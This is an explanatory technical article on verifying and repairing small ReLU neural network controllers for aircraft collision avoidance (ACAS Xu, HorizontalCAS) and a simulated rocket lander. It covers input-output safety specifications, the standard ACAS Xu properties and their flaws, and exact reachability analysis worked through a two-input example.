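# Repairing Neural Network Controllers with Input-Output Safety Specifications and Reachability Analysis: Aircraft Collision Avoidance and Rocket Landing

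## Two neural controllers, one for avoiding aircraft and one for landing a rocket

A neural network controller takes in measurements of a vehicle's situation and outputs a command, such as a left turn or a change of throttle. Engineers train the network on examples or by trial and error instead of writing its rule by hand, so the rule is spread over thousands of numerical weights. The network can give wrong commands, sometimes across whole regions of its input space. Repair means changing the network until it meets an explicit safety requirement, while keeping the rest of its behaviour as far as possible. Researchers find the faults and confirm that they are gone using reachability analysis, which computes all the outputs a network can produce from a given set of inputs.

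This work has been tested on two controllers. One is a family of networks that advises an uncrewed aircraft how to turn away from another aircraft, and the other lands a simulated rocket on a barge. Exact calculations about them are feasible only because both are tiny by the standards of current AI.

### ReLU networks

Both controllers use rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU computes x, a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, and outputs max(0, x), which is x if x is positive and zero otherwise.

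Suppose a controller has a single unit. Its input d is the distance to another aircraft in nautical miles, and its output is a turn rate in degrees per second:

turn rate = max(0, 6 − 2d)

The command is 4 degrees per second at one mile, 2 at two miles, and zero from three miles outward. Its graph is a straight line that slopes down to a kink at d = 3 and is flat after that. The function is called "piecewise linear" because each piece is a linear function plus a constant.

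A larger network stacks such units in layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's outputs as its inputs. If V is the list of values in one layer, the next layer holds max(0, WV + b), where W is a table of weights, b is a list of constants, and the maximum applies to each entry separately. Feeding one piecewise linear function into another gives a piecewise linear function, so the whole network is piecewise linear however many layers it has. With several inputs, the kinks become flat boundaries that divide the input space into polygons or their higher-dimensional equivalents. Yang, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Repair with Reachability Analysis*, define a linear region as a largest convex set of inputs on which the network acts as a single linear function plus a constant.

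The number of regions can be very large. Each unit is either on (passing its value through) or off (outputting zero), so n units allow up to 2ⁿ on-off patterns. Some patterns never occur, and units can switch without putting a kink in the network's output. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) uses a toy network with two hidden units whose output always equals its input. One way to build such a network is max(0, x) − max(0, −x), where the two kinks at zero cancel exactly. But a network of 300 units still allows up to about 10⁹⁰ patterns, too many to list one by one.

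### ACAS Xu: from a table to 45 networks

ACAS Xu is the version of the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X for uncrewed aircraft. When all other means of keeping two aircraft apart have failed, it gives its own aircraft (the "ownship") instructions for avoiding the other (the "intruder").

The designers set this up as a Markov decision process. That is a model with a set of states, a set of actions, and a probability for each possible next state that depends only on the present state and the action taken. Bad outcomes carry a cost, a near-collision above all. The score of taking action a in state s is then the immediate cost plus the average cost of what follows, provided that every later action is the best one available:

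Q(s, a) = cost(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · min Q(s′, a′)

The sum runs over possible next states s′, and the minimum over the next action a′. A computer on the ground can calculate these scores in advance for a grid of states and store them in a table. In flight, the system looks up its current state in the table and chooses the action with the best score.

The table is too large to fit easily on an aircraft's computer. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026), a German Aerospace Center study, puts the raw output of the calculation at hundreds of gigabytes. Even after being reduced by a factor of about 180, the horizontal table takes up more than 2 GB, and embedding the system would require at least 4 GiB of memory. Avionics computers have limited memory, and one current flight management computer cited in the study has 512 MB.

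So researchers trained neural networks to imitate the table. They first used a single network and then, to make each lookup faster, an array of 45 smaller ones. According to Katz and colleagues, the array needs less than 3 MB in place of the 2 GB. The state has seven components:

| Input | Meaning | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| ρ | Distance from ownship to intruder | Continuous |
| θ | Angle to the intruder, relative to the ownship's heading | Continuous |
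| ψ | Heading of the intruder, relative to the ownship's heading | Continuous |
| v_own | Speed of the ownship | Continuous |
| v_int | Speed of the intruder | Continuous |
| τ | Time until loss of vertical separation | Discretised |
| a_prev | Previous advisory | Discretised |

The two discretised inputs select the network, which takes the five continuous ones as its inputs. With five possible previous advisories, the 45 combinations require nine values of τ. When τ is zero, the two aircraft are already too close in altitude, so only a turn can separate them.

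Each network has five outputs, one score for each advisory: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn changes the heading by 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn by 3, so even a strong turn takes a minute to reverse course. The scores represent penalties, so the controller chooses the advisory with the lowest score.

All 45 networks have the same architecture, with six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs each. Each network has 13,305 weights and biases, for a total of just under 600,000. At four bytes each, these take up 2.4 MB, which matches the published figure.

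The original implementations interpolated between the table's entries, which keeps each in-between score within the range of the scores around it. The compressed network matches the table closely where training succeeded, but its scores between the training points are not guaranteed to stay within that range. Katz and colleagues note that the network's smoothness can be an advantage and that networks sometimes outperform the table. But a network can also give a bad command between table entries, where comparing it with the table would not reveal the error.

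### Prototype, standard and what flies in 2026

Katz and colleagues describe the 45 networks as an early prototype of ACAS Xu. The industry standard for ACAS Xu, DO-386, appeared in December 2020, more than three years after their paper, and the standardised system has more capabilities. By Christensen and colleagues' account, it directs the aircraft toward a target track angle (a direction over the ground) instead of choosing among four fixed turns, it can reverse an earlier instruction, and it combines horizontal and vertical advice. It also still uses a table. AIN's *KDCA Crash Places Spotlight on Collision Avoidance* (2026) quotes the European air traffic organisation Eurocontrol describing the ACAS X alerting logic as based on "a numeric lookup table". A fault or a safety proof found for one of the 45 networks therefore applies to a research prototype and does not carry over to certified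 equipment.

There is little certified equipment to which this work could apply. Airliners today use ACAS X's predecessor, TCAS II, whose latest installed version is 7.1 and which tells pilots only to adjust their climb or descent, never to turn. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved a standard for ACAS Xa, the variant for ordinary fixed-wing aircraft, in 2020, but has yet to certify a commercial product, according to the aviation news site The Air Current. ACAS Xa is also approved in Europe, but no operator had deployed it as of June 2026. A product manager at the avionics maker ACSS told AIN not to expect it before 2035 to 2040 unless Congress forces faster adoption.

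ACAS Xu may arrive sooner. On 2 March 2026 the FAA released the orders that allow manufacturers to certify ACAS Xu equipment, and AIN reports that ACSS plans to do so in 2027. Flight testing of related systems is under way. *Reliable Robotics flight tests validate detect and avoid capability for uncrewed aircraft* (Sampson, 2026) describes FAA-contracted tests of a system that builds on ACAS X and is intended for large uncrewed aircraft.

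### HorizontalCAS, the open-source version

Researchers who want to retrain a collision-avoidance network cannot easily use the 45 ACAS Xu networks, because the data behind them are not public. They can instead use HorizontalCAS, an open-source, simplified system inspired by the early ACAS Xu prototypes, whose lookup tables come with the code. A companion system, VerticalCAS, serves the same purpose for climbs and descents.

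HorizontalCAS keeps the five turn advisories and drops two of the continuous inputs. Both aircraft fly at a fixed 200 feet per second, so each network takes only the distance and the two angles as inputs. There is one network for each combination of eight τ values and five previous advisories, or 40 in total. Christensen and colleagues describe τ here as the time to the closest point of approach. The table behind each network has 32 distances, 41 bearings and 41 relative headings, or 53,792 grid points.

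HorizontalCAS selects the advisory with the highest score, whereas ACAS Xu selects the one with the lowest. Applying the ACAS Xu convention to HorizontalCAS would therefore select the worst advisory.

HorizontalCAS is a greatly simplified version of ACAS Xu. The ACAS Xu standard covers speeds from 0 to 600 knots, and Christensen and colleagues estimate that a comparably fine grid over its full range would have about 1.2 billion states for each network, roughly 20,000 times as many as HorizontalCAS. Good results on HorizontalCAS are evidence that a method works, but they give little indication of whether it would work on the full system.

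Even the small table is hard to copy perfectly. Christensen and colleagues trained their own HorizontalCAS networks on every grid point and kept the best of five attempts for each. On average, those networks gave the table's advisory at 99.65% of the points, which leaves nearly 190 wrong entries per network. They suspect that the angles cause some of these errors, because −180° and +180° are the same direction but sit at opposite ends of the input range, and nothing in a standard network's design makes it treat them alike.

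### The rocket lander

The second controller lands a simulated rocket stage on a barge at sea. It appears in a later paper by Yang, Yamaguchi and colleagues, also titled *Neural Network Repair with Reachability Analysis*. The rocket is modeled on the first stage of SpaceX's Falcon 9, and the simulation was adapted from the lunar lander, a small game-like exercise popular in research on learning by trial and error. The results apply to this simulated benchmark, not to flight software or a real Falcon 9.

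The simulated rocket has a main engine on a swivel joint at the bottom and two nitrogen thrusters fixed to the sides near the top. The barge moves horizontally, and the controller has to land the rocket on its centre without letting the rocket tip over or crash.

It does so with three actions, all of them continuous:

- the power of the main engine, from 0 to 1;
- the angle φ of the main engine relative to the rocket's body;
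- the side thrust, from −1 (right thruster at full throttle, left one off) to 1 (the reverse).

The network takes nine numbers as input. Six are the rocket's horizontal and vertical position relative to the barge, its horizontal and vertical velocity, its tilt, and its rate of spin. The other three are the previous values of the three actions, much as the ACAS Xu state includes the previous advisory.

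The network has five hidden layers of 20 ReLUs each. It has fewer than 2,000 weights and constants, about a seventh as many as a single ACAS Xu network. A final function, the hyperbolic tangent, squeezes each output into the range from −1 to 1. Because the hyperbolic tangent is a curve, the full network is not piecewise linear. But the function never changes a sign, so the piecewise linear part is enough to answer safety questions that concern only the sign of an output, such as whether the engine points left or right.

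The collision-avoidance networks imitate a table of precomputed correct answers, so a repair can take the right output from the table. The rocket lander's network instead learned by trial and error to collect reward, so when one of its commands is unsafe, there is no reference that supplies the right one.

### Why testing falls short

The obvious way to check either controller is to run it many times and watch what it does. In aviation, these runs can number in the millions. Katz and colleagues mention 1.5 million simulated encounters for the collision-avoidance system, and MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Can AI replace air traffic controllers* (2025) describes millions of simulated near misses for ACAS X.

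If the simulated encounters resemble real traffic, such tests give a good estimate of how often the system fails in practice, but they cannot rule out a faulty region between the tested points. For a rough calculation, suppose each of the 1.5 million encounters lasts 100 seconds. ACAS X updates its advice about once a second, so this gives 150 million evaluations, or about 3.3 million for each of the 45 networks if they divide evenly. Spread over a five-dimensional grid, that is only 20 values per input. The tested bearings would be 18 degrees apart, so for an intruder 10,000 feet away, neighbouring test positions would be about 3,000 feet apart. Real test encounters also cluster around common situations, so rare ones get even thinner coverage.

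Halving the spacing between test points in all five inputs takes 32 times as many points and still leaves gaps. Katz and colleagues conclude that simulation cannot prove that a network with continuous inputs is free of faults. Piecewise linearity offers a way around this problem, because a computer can check every input in any one linear region at once.

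## What an input-output safety specification says

Checking a network region by region only helps once someone has written down which commands are wrong in which situations. For neural controllers, this is usually an input-output specification, also called a safety property, which pairs a set of inputs with a set of outputs that the network must never produce on them. Software can check exactly whether a network meets the specification, but not whether whoever wrote it chose the right two sets. Among the published collision-avoidance properties, violating one turned out to be harmless, and at least one other appears to be printed backwards.

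### The definition

The 2022 repair paper by Yang and colleagues defines a safety property by two parts:

- an input set I, which gives every input a lower and an upper limit and therefore forms a box;
- an unsafe output set U, which is a polytope (a convex region with flat sides) or a union of several polytopes.

Each polytope contains the outputs y that satisfy Ay + b ≤ 0, where A is a table of numbers and b a list of constants. Each row is one linear inequality. If f is the network and f(I) its reachable set, meaning all the outputs it can produce from inputs in I, then the network is safe on the property when

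f(I) ∩ U = ∅

In words, no input in I maps into U. A single input that does is a counterexample.

The one-unit controller has turn rate y = max(0, 6 − 2d), where d is the distance to the other aircraft in miles. If it must turn faster than 3 degrees per second whenever the other aircraft is within one mile, then I is 0 ≤ d ≤ 1 and U is y − 3 ≤ 0. The outputs on I range from 4 to 6, so the controller is safe. If the requirement extends to two miles, the outputs range from 2 to 6 and the controller is unsafe, with an unsafe input region from 1.5 to 2 miles.

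For ACAS Xu, let y₁ be the score for clear of conflict and y₂ to y₅ the scores for the four turns. The lowest score wins. The requirement "clear of conflict must not win" has this unsafe set:

y₁ − y₂ ≤ 0, y₁ − y₃ ≤ 0, y₁ − y₄ ≤ 0, y₁ − y₅ ≤ 0

All four inequalities must hold at once, so this set is a single polytope. The requirement "strong right must win" fails if any one of the other four scores is lower, so its unsafe set is a union of four overlapping polytopes, each defined by one inequality.

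*A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2023) instead pairs the input set with a set of allowed outputs. It adds a "satisfaction function" that is zero or more exactly when the output is allowed. For "clear of conflict must not win", this function could be y₁ minus the lowest of the other four scores. Its minimum over the input box shows whether the network violates the specification and, if so, how large the worst violation is.

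The annual competition for verification tools uses the opposite convention. Each specification file describes a counterexample, and a tool proves the network safe by showing that none exists (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024, *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*). Because the file lists what must not happen, a reader can easily get an inequality the wrong way round.

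### Robustness and closed-loop safety are different claims

Much of the research on verifying neural networks concerns robustness. Katz and colleagues call a network δ-locally robust at an input x if it gives the same advisory for every input that differs from x by at most δ in each coordinate. They tried five values of δ at each of five input points on one ACAS Xu network. At one of the points, the advisory changed somewhere within 0.05 of x but nowhere within 0.025. At three others, it did not change within 0.1, the largest δ they tried.

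Local robustness fits the same format. The box surrounds x, and the unsafe set contains every output that selects a different advisory from the one the network gives at x. Robustness therefore takes the network's own output at x as the correct answer. A network that reports clear of conflict in the last second before a head-on collision, and does the same for all neighbouring inputs, is still robust there. A safety property forbids a particular advisory regardless of the network's output at x.

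An input-output specification is also an open-loop property, meaning it concerns only one evaluation of the network. Closed-loop safety means that the controller and vehicle together never enter an unsafe state over time. Brix and colleagues give the example of a network that drives a car and must keep a safe distance over some period. Proving that it does requires a model of how the vehicle moves and responds, which an input-output specification cannot include. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) uses such a model for networks that advise aircraft to climb or descend. In that model, the response to an advisory is random because a pilot may react late or may already be accelerating in the opposite direction.

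### The ten ACAS Xu properties

Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties, φ1 to φ10, for the 45 ACAS Xu networks. They number the networks by previous advisory and by τ, the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation. Advisories 1 to 5 are clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The nine values of τ are 0, 1, 5, 10, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 seconds. For example, N2,9 is the network for a previous advisory of weak left and a τ of 100 seconds.

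| Property | Situation | Requirement | Networks tested | Result in 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| φ1 | Intruder distant and much slower | Score for clear of conflict is at most 1,500 | All 45 | Held on 41, undecided on 4 |
| φ2 | Same as φ1 | Clear of conflict does not have the highest (worst) score | The 36 whose previous advisory was a turn | Failed on 35 |
| φ3 | Intruder directly ahead and approaching | Clear of conflict does not win | All but N1,7, N1,8 and N1,9 | Held on all 42 |
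| φ4 | Intruder directly ahead, flying away but slower | Clear of conflict does not win | Same as φ3 | Held on all 42 |
| φ5 | Intruder near, approaching from the left | Strong right wins | N1,1 | Held |
| φ6 | Intruder sufficiently far away | Clear of conflict wins | N1,1 | Held |
| φ7 | Large vertical separation | Neither strong turn wins | N1,9 | Undecided |
| φ8 | Large vertical separation, previous weak left | Clear of conflict or weak left wins | N2,9 | Failed |
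| φ9 | Intruder nearby, previous weak right | Strong left wins | N3,3 | Held |
| φ10 | Intruder far away | Clear of conflict wins | N4,5 | Held |

"Undecided" means that the verifier ran out of time.

The paper's appendix states the properties as formulas. Distances are in feet, speeds in feet per second, and angles in radians, measured anticlockwise. Any input that a formula leaves out can take any value in its range.

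- **φ2.** Inputs: ρ ≥ 55,947.691, v_own ≥ 1,145, v_int ≤ 60. Unsafe outputs: y₁ is the highest score.
- **φ3.** Inputs: 1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980, v_int ≥ 960. Unsafe outputs: y₁ is the lowest score.
- **φ4.** Inputs: 1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ = 0, v_own ≥ 1,000, 700 ≤ v_int ≤ 800. Unsafe outputs: y₁ is the lowest score.

Some of these situations are unusual. In φ2, the ownship flies at 678 knots or more, and the intruder is over nine nautical miles away, flying at 36 knots or less. The later ACAS Xu standard covers speeds only up to 600 knots, according to Christensen and colleagues, so every input in φ1 and φ2 is outside that range.

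In φ3, the aircraft are at most 1,800 feet apart and closing at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they are less than a second from meeting. An immediate strong turn would move the ownship about 22 feet sideways in that time. Muraro's University of Padova master's thesis, *Deep Learning Meets Formal Methods*, defines a near midair collision as a pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. If the two aircraft are already at the same altitude, no turn advisory can prevent a near midair collision. All 42 networks satisfy φ3, but that does not show that any of them would have advised a turn early enough.

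The ten properties are still the standard test. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) uses them but applies φ1 to φ4 to all 45 networks, for a total of 186 checks, compared with 171 in the 2017 paper. The additions include φ3 and φ4 on N1,7, N1,8 and N1,9. Katz and colleagues do not explain why they left out those three networks. They probably did so because these networks cover cases where the aircraft are at least a minute from reaching the same altitude and no turn is under way, so clear of conflict can be the right advice. If so, a network that correctly advises clear of conflict could fail the competition's version of φ3.

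### φ2: a violation judged acceptable

Katz and colleagues report that the failures on φ2 were "later determined to be acceptable behavior", without saying who determined this. They attribute the failures to the networks' strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory. If the aircraft was already turning, the network may keep it turning even when the intruder is far away. φ2 applies only to networks whose previous advisory was a turn, so it tests the cases where this bias matters.

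A bias towards repeating weak left explains why weak left has the best (lowest) score, but not why clear of conflict has the worst, behind even a strong right turn. The order of the other scores makes no difference in flight, though, because the controller acts only on the lowest one.

That makes φ2 an odd target for repair. Yang and colleagues (2022) found that in N2,1, which fails φ2, y₅ is usually the second-highest score when y₁ is the highest. The smallest change that satisfies φ2 in those cases lowers y₁ and raises y₅ until they swap places. The lowest score stays the same, so the repaired network can pass φ2 and still give the same advisory as before.

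φ8 failed for a more serious reason. The counterexample on N2,9 contradicted the lookup table that the network was supposed to imitate. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and Katz and colleagues planned to remove it by retraining.

Later repair studies count both kinds of failure as "unsafe". Yang and colleagues start from 35 unsafe networks and treat two as hard cases, N1,9 because of φ7 and N2,9 because of φ8. The other 33 must violate a different property. That leaves φ2, because Katz and colleagues found no violation of φ1, φ3, φ4, φ5, φ6, φ9 or φ10 on any network they tested, although one of the four undecided checks of φ1 could hide a violation. Boetius and colleagues list 34 networks to repair for φ2, which fits if N2,9 violates both φ2 and φ8. So 33 of the 35 networks, or 94%, appear to violate only φ2.

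Some studies, including *Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification* (2021), count 36 unsafe networks. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to numerical rounding.

These networks can still be a fair test of a repair method, because removing a violation is the same mathematical task whether or not the violation is dangerous, and every method is tested on the same networks. But for 33 of the 35 networks, the repair removed behaviour that had already been judged acceptable, so "35 of 35 unsafe networks repaired" does not mean that 35 dangerous controllers became safe.

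### One unsafe set for opposite requirements

φ2 forbids the highest score for clear of conflict, while φ3 and φ4 forbid the lowest. The two directions follow from the situations. When the intruder is distant and slow, clear of conflict should not look like the worst choice. When it is close and directly ahead, clear of conflict should not be the choice at all.

The 2021 preprint by Yang and colleagues adapts these properties to HorizontalCAS, the open-source system. Property 1 covers a distant, slow intruder, property 2 a close one approaching head-on, and property 3 a close one flying in the same direction. For all three, the preprint requires that the output for clear of conflict "should not be the minimum", and it defines the same unsafe set: y₁ ≤ y₂, y₁ ≤ y₃, y₁ ≤ y₄ and y₁ ≤ y₅. The meaning of this set depends on whether the controller selects the advisory with the lowest or the highest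 output.

| Property as printed | If the highest score wins | If the lowest score wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1: distant, slow intruder | Clear of conflict must not rank last (sensible) | Clear of conflict must not win (backwards) |
| 2: close, head-on | Clear of conflict must not rank last (backwards) | Clear of conflict must not win (sensible) |
| 3: close, same direction | Clear of conflict must not rank last (backwards) | Clear of conflict must not win (sensible) |

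At least one property is backwards whether the network chooses the advisory with the highest output or the lowest. According to the preprint, the highest output wins, as in HorizontalCAS, so two of the three properties are backwards as printed. In a head-on encounter at 1,500 feet, a network that chooses clear of conflict would pass, while one that ranks it last would count as unsafe.

A second problem with Property 3 is that it doesn't require the intruder to be slower than the ownship, as φ4 does to ensure that the gap between them is closing. The preprint requires only v_own ≥ 900 and v_int ≥ 700, within ranges that go up to 1,000. This includes an intruder at 1,000 feet per second pulling away from an ownship at 900, where clear of conflict may well be the right advice.

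The description of the networks leaves it unclear which system the properties were meant for. The preprint describes HorizontalCAS as having 45 networks with five inputs each, including the speeds of both aircraft, which matches ACAS Xu. The original HorizontalCAS paper, *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019), describes 40 networks with three inputs each.

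All of this concerns the printed text, and the code behind the experiments may have used different sets. The 2022 paper by Yang and colleagues, which works on the ACAS Xu networks, correctly defines the unsafe set of φ2 as the set where y₁ is the maximum. Muraro's thesis also makes the change that HorizontalCAS requires by restating φ3 as "clear of conflict does not have the maximal score". All 40 of Muraro's networks met that version without retraining.

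A verifier cannot detect a reversed inequality in a specification, because it receives only a network, an input set and an output set. It will check the reversed property correctly and may return a valid proof. The error does more harm in repair, because retraining pushes the network away from the right ranking and stops once the network produces the wrong one.

Muraro's thesis contains another slip of this kind. One property is worded to require a strong right in response to a nearby intruder after a previous weak left, but the line beneath it requires strong left to have the maximal score. Another requirement in the thesis, a strong left after a previous weak right, conflicts with the table that the networks were trained to copy. Muraro's loop of retraining and checking enforced it anyway, but took about 44 rounds per repaired network, compared with 11 for a property requiring a strong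 right when an intruder approaches from the left. The extra rounds hinted at the conflict, but the final proof was just as valid.

### How much of the input space the properties cover

Even a correctly written property applies only inside its input box. The 2021 preprint by Yang and colleagues gives the full range of each input: distance from 0 to 56,000 feet, both angles from −π to π, ownship speed from 100 to 1,000 feet per second, and intruder speed from 0 to 1,000 feet per second. A property's share of the total input volume is the product of the fractions of each range that it covers.

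Property 1 restricts only the distance and the two speeds:

(6,000 / 56,000) × (100 / 900) × (60 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0007, or 0.07%

Property 2 restricts all five inputs:

(300 / 56,000) × (0.12 / 2π) × (0.0416 / 2π) × (120 / 900) × (140 / 1,000) ≈ 1.3 × 10⁻⁸

That is about one part in 79 million. Property 3 fixes ψ at zero, so its box has no volume. The three properties therefore leave the network unconstrained on more than 99.9% of its inputs.

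The original ACAS Xu properties do not cover much more. For 40 of the 45 networks, only properties from φ1 to φ4 apply. Nearly all of the volume they cover is the box that φ1 and φ2 share, which is about 0.02% of the input space.

These percentages don't measure risk, because volume counts every combination of inputs equally. Most combinations put the aircraft miles apart and in no danger, and real encounters are not spread evenly over the box. The percentages also depend on the choice of coordinates. If the intruder's position is measured by area on a map instead of by distance, property 1's share nearly doubles, to 0.14%, and property 2's falls by a factor of 17, although the situations are exactly as dangerous as before.

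A small box can also matter because of where it sits. Two aircraft on a head-on collision course at the speeds in property 2 must pass through the band between 1,800 and 1,500 feet. But they cross it in less than 0.18 seconds, and ACAS X updates its advice about once a second, so in more than four out of five such encounters the controller would never evaluate the network inside the box.

The properties leave out nearly all inputs, and a proof that the network satisfies them guarantees nothing about its behavior on those inputs. The properties may still cover most of the dangerous cases, but anyone relying on the proof needs a separate argument about which inputs matter.

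It is easy to write a broader property. For example, φ7 lets all five inputs vary over their full ranges, so proving it would rule out strong turns for every input to N1,9. But it is the only one of the ten properties on which the 2017 verifier reached no answer at all.

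## Computing a network's unsafe inputs exactly

For the one-unit controller, a line of algebra gave the unsafe input region, from 1.5 to 2 miles. The same algebra works on a larger network if a computer applies it to one linear piece at a time. Finding the pieces is the hard part, because nobody knows in advance which on-off patterns occur inside a specification's input box and where they occur.

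Exact reachability analysis finds a network's unsafe inputs by passing the whole input box through the network and splitting it along the way. The resulting region contains every unsafe input in the box and no safe ones. The 2017 verifier of Katz and colleagues stops at a single counterexample. That shows that the network is unsafe but not how much of the box is unsafe, which matters for repair.

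### Pushing a set of inputs through the network

The 2021 preprint by Yang and colleagues lays out the procedure. It starts with the input box, which is a polytope, and goes through these steps:

1. Multiply the polytope by the layer's weights and add the constants. The result is another polytope, whose coordinates are the values z₁, z₂ and so on that enter the layer's ReLUs.
2. For each unit i, find the lowest and highest values of zᵢ on the polytope. If zᵢ is never negative, the ReLU changes nothing. If zᵢ is never positive, set that coordinate to zero everywhere. If zᵢ takes both signs, cut the polytope along zᵢ = 0 and treat each half according to its sign.
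3. Repeat for every remaining hidden layer, then apply the output layer's weights.
4. Intersect each of the resulting output polytopes with the unsafe output set U.
5. Trace each overlap back to the inputs that produce it.

The order of the units within a layer makes no difference. The procedure cuts along the kinks, so the network is linear on each final piece. These pieces can be smaller than the network's linear regions. For example, the toy network whose two kinks cancel has a single linear region, but the procedure still cuts it in two at zero.

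### A worked example with two inputs

Take a network with two inputs between 0 and 1, two hidden units and one output:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

y = h₁ + h₂

The specification forbids y ≥ 0.75 anywhere on the input square.

The first layer's weights give z₁ = x₁ − x₂ and z₂ = x₁ + x₂ − 1. They move the corners of the square as follows:

| Input corner | z₁ | z₂ |
|---|---|---|
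| (0, 0) | 0 | −1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | −1 | 0 |

Both z₁ and z₂ run from −1 to 1, so both units force a cut. The line z₁ = 0 is the diagonal x₁ = x₂ of the input square, and z₂ = 0 is the other diagonal. The two cuts leave four triangles that meet at the centre, (1/2, 1/2). Here they are also the network's four linear regions, because y has a different formula on each:

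| Triangle | Corners | Units that are on | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | (1, 0), (1, 1), (1/2, 1/2) | Both | y = 2x₁ − 1 |
| Bottom | (0, 0), (1, 0), (1/2, 1/2) | h₁ | y = x₁ − x₂ |
| Top | (0, 1), (1, 1), (1/2, 1/2) | h₂ | y = x₁ + x₂ − 1 |
| Left | (0, 0), (0, 1), (1/2, 1/2) | Neither | y = 0 |

The last step is to cut each triangle along y = 0.75. In the bottom triangle, y is 1 at the corner (1, 0) and 0 at the other two corners. Since y is linear there, it falls from 1 to 0.75 a quarter of the way along each side that leaves (1, 0). Those points are (3/4, 0) and (7/8, 1/8), and together with (1, 0) they enclose the unsafe inputs. The same calculation for the other triangles gives:

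| Triangle | Vertices of the unsafe polygon | Area |
|---|---|---|
| Right | (7/8, 1/8), (1, 0), (1, 1), (7/8, 7/8) | 7/64 |
| Bottom | (3/4, 0), (1, 0), (7/8, 1/8) | 1/64 |
| Top | (3/4, 1), (1, 1), (7/8, 7/8) | 1/64 |
| Left | None | 0 |

The unsafe input region has an area of 9/64, so about 14% of the inputs are unsafe. It is a strip along the right-hand edge of the square, an eighth wide in the middle and a quarter wide at the top and bottom. The strip is not convex, because the points (3/4, 0) and (3/4, 1) are both unsafe but their midpoint, where y is only 0.5, is safe. No single convex polytope can describe the region, so the method returns a list of polytopes.

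Random testing would find this fault almost at once. But if the specification forbade only y ≥ 0.999, the unsafe inputs would cover about 0.05% of the square, and a thousand random tests would miss all of them about 61% of the time. The exact calculation would still take the same steps and return three polygons.

### Tracing unsafe outputs back to inputs

Running the network backwards from an unsafe output does not work, because a unit that is off loses information about its input. In the bottom triangle h₂ is zero everywhere, so the network maps the whole triangle to a line segment of hidden values. The inputs (3/4, 0) and (7/8, 1/8) both produce h₁ = 3/4 and h₂ = 0, so they can't be distinguished using those values or anything computed from them.

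The solution is to store each vertex's original input alongside its current position. Everything computed so far is linear on each piece, so if a cut creates a new vertex a quarter of the way along an edge, its input lies a quarter of the way along the matching edge in the input space. When a piece reaches the output, the inputs that produced its vertices are therefore already known. *Reachability Analysis for Feed-Forward Neural Networks using Face Lattices* (2020) uses such pairs to find every input that leads to a violation.

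Each unsafe piece is therefore a pair of polytopes, one of inputs and one of outputs, and a linear function plus a constant maps the vertices of the input polytope to those of the output polytope. The 2022 paper by Yang and colleagues relies on this pairing for repair, using the vertices to represent the whole region during retraining.

### The facet-vertex incidence matrix

A computer can store a polytope as a list of inequalities or a list of vertices. Vertices are convenient for the procedure above, but a cut creates new vertices only where it crosses an edge, and the list doesn't show which pairs of vertices share an edge. Yang, Johnson and colleagues (2021) solve this in *Reachability analysis of deep ReLU neural networks using facet-vertex incidence* by storing a table of zeros and ones alongside the vertices.

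A facet is a flat side of a polytope with one dimension less than the polytope itself: an edge of a polygon, or a face of a cube. The facet-vertex incidence matrix has a row for each facet and a column for each vertex. An entry is 1 if the vertex lies on the facet and 0 if it does not. This is the matrix for the input square in the example:

| Facet | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
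| Bottom | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Right | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Top | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Left | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The matrix contains the polytope's entire structure but no coordinates. In particular, an edge joins two vertices exactly when no third vertex lies on every facet that the two share. The corners (0, 0) and (1, 0) share the bottom facet, and no other corner lies on it, so an edge joins them. The corners (0, 0) and (1, 1) share no facet, so no edge joins them.

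This saves a lot of work when the algorithm cuts a polytope. The algorithm looks up the sign of zᵢ at each vertex and computes a crossing point only on edges whose ends have opposite signs. Each new vertex lies on every facet that contained the edge and on the new facet that the cut creates. An ACAS Xu input box has five dimensions and 32 corners. If a cut leaves 16 corners on each side, there are 256 pairs of corners on opposite sides, but the box has only 80 edges. Without the matrix, the algorithm would have to work out which pairs are joined by an edge, or it would add points that are not vertices to its list.

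The earlier face-lattice method recorded every face of every dimension and which faces contain which. A five-dimensional box has 243 faces, counting the box itself, and a nine-dimensional box like the rocket lander's has 19,683. The facet-vertex matrix has 10 rows and 32 columns for the five-dimensional box, and 18 rows and 512 columns for the nine-dimensional one.

**A layer's weights leave the matrix unchanged.** Multiplying by weights and adding constants can stretch, turn or shear a polytope, but it keeps flat sides flat. The bottom edge of the input square runs from (0, 0) to (1, 0). The first layer's weights and constants move its ends to (0, −1) and (1, 0), and every other point of the edge lies on the straight line between them. Each corner is still on the same two edges, so the algorithm updates the coordinates and keeps the matrix.

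The map can also flatten a polytope, as when h₂ collapses the bottom triangle onto a segment. The stored matrix then no longer describes the shape of the flattened set, but it still describes the matching piece of the input space, which the algorithm needs to cut and eventually return. Because the matrix describes this input piece, a wide layer does not by itself make the matrix larger. An ACAS Xu layer has 50 units, but a five-dimensional set of inputs stays at most five-dimensional inside it.

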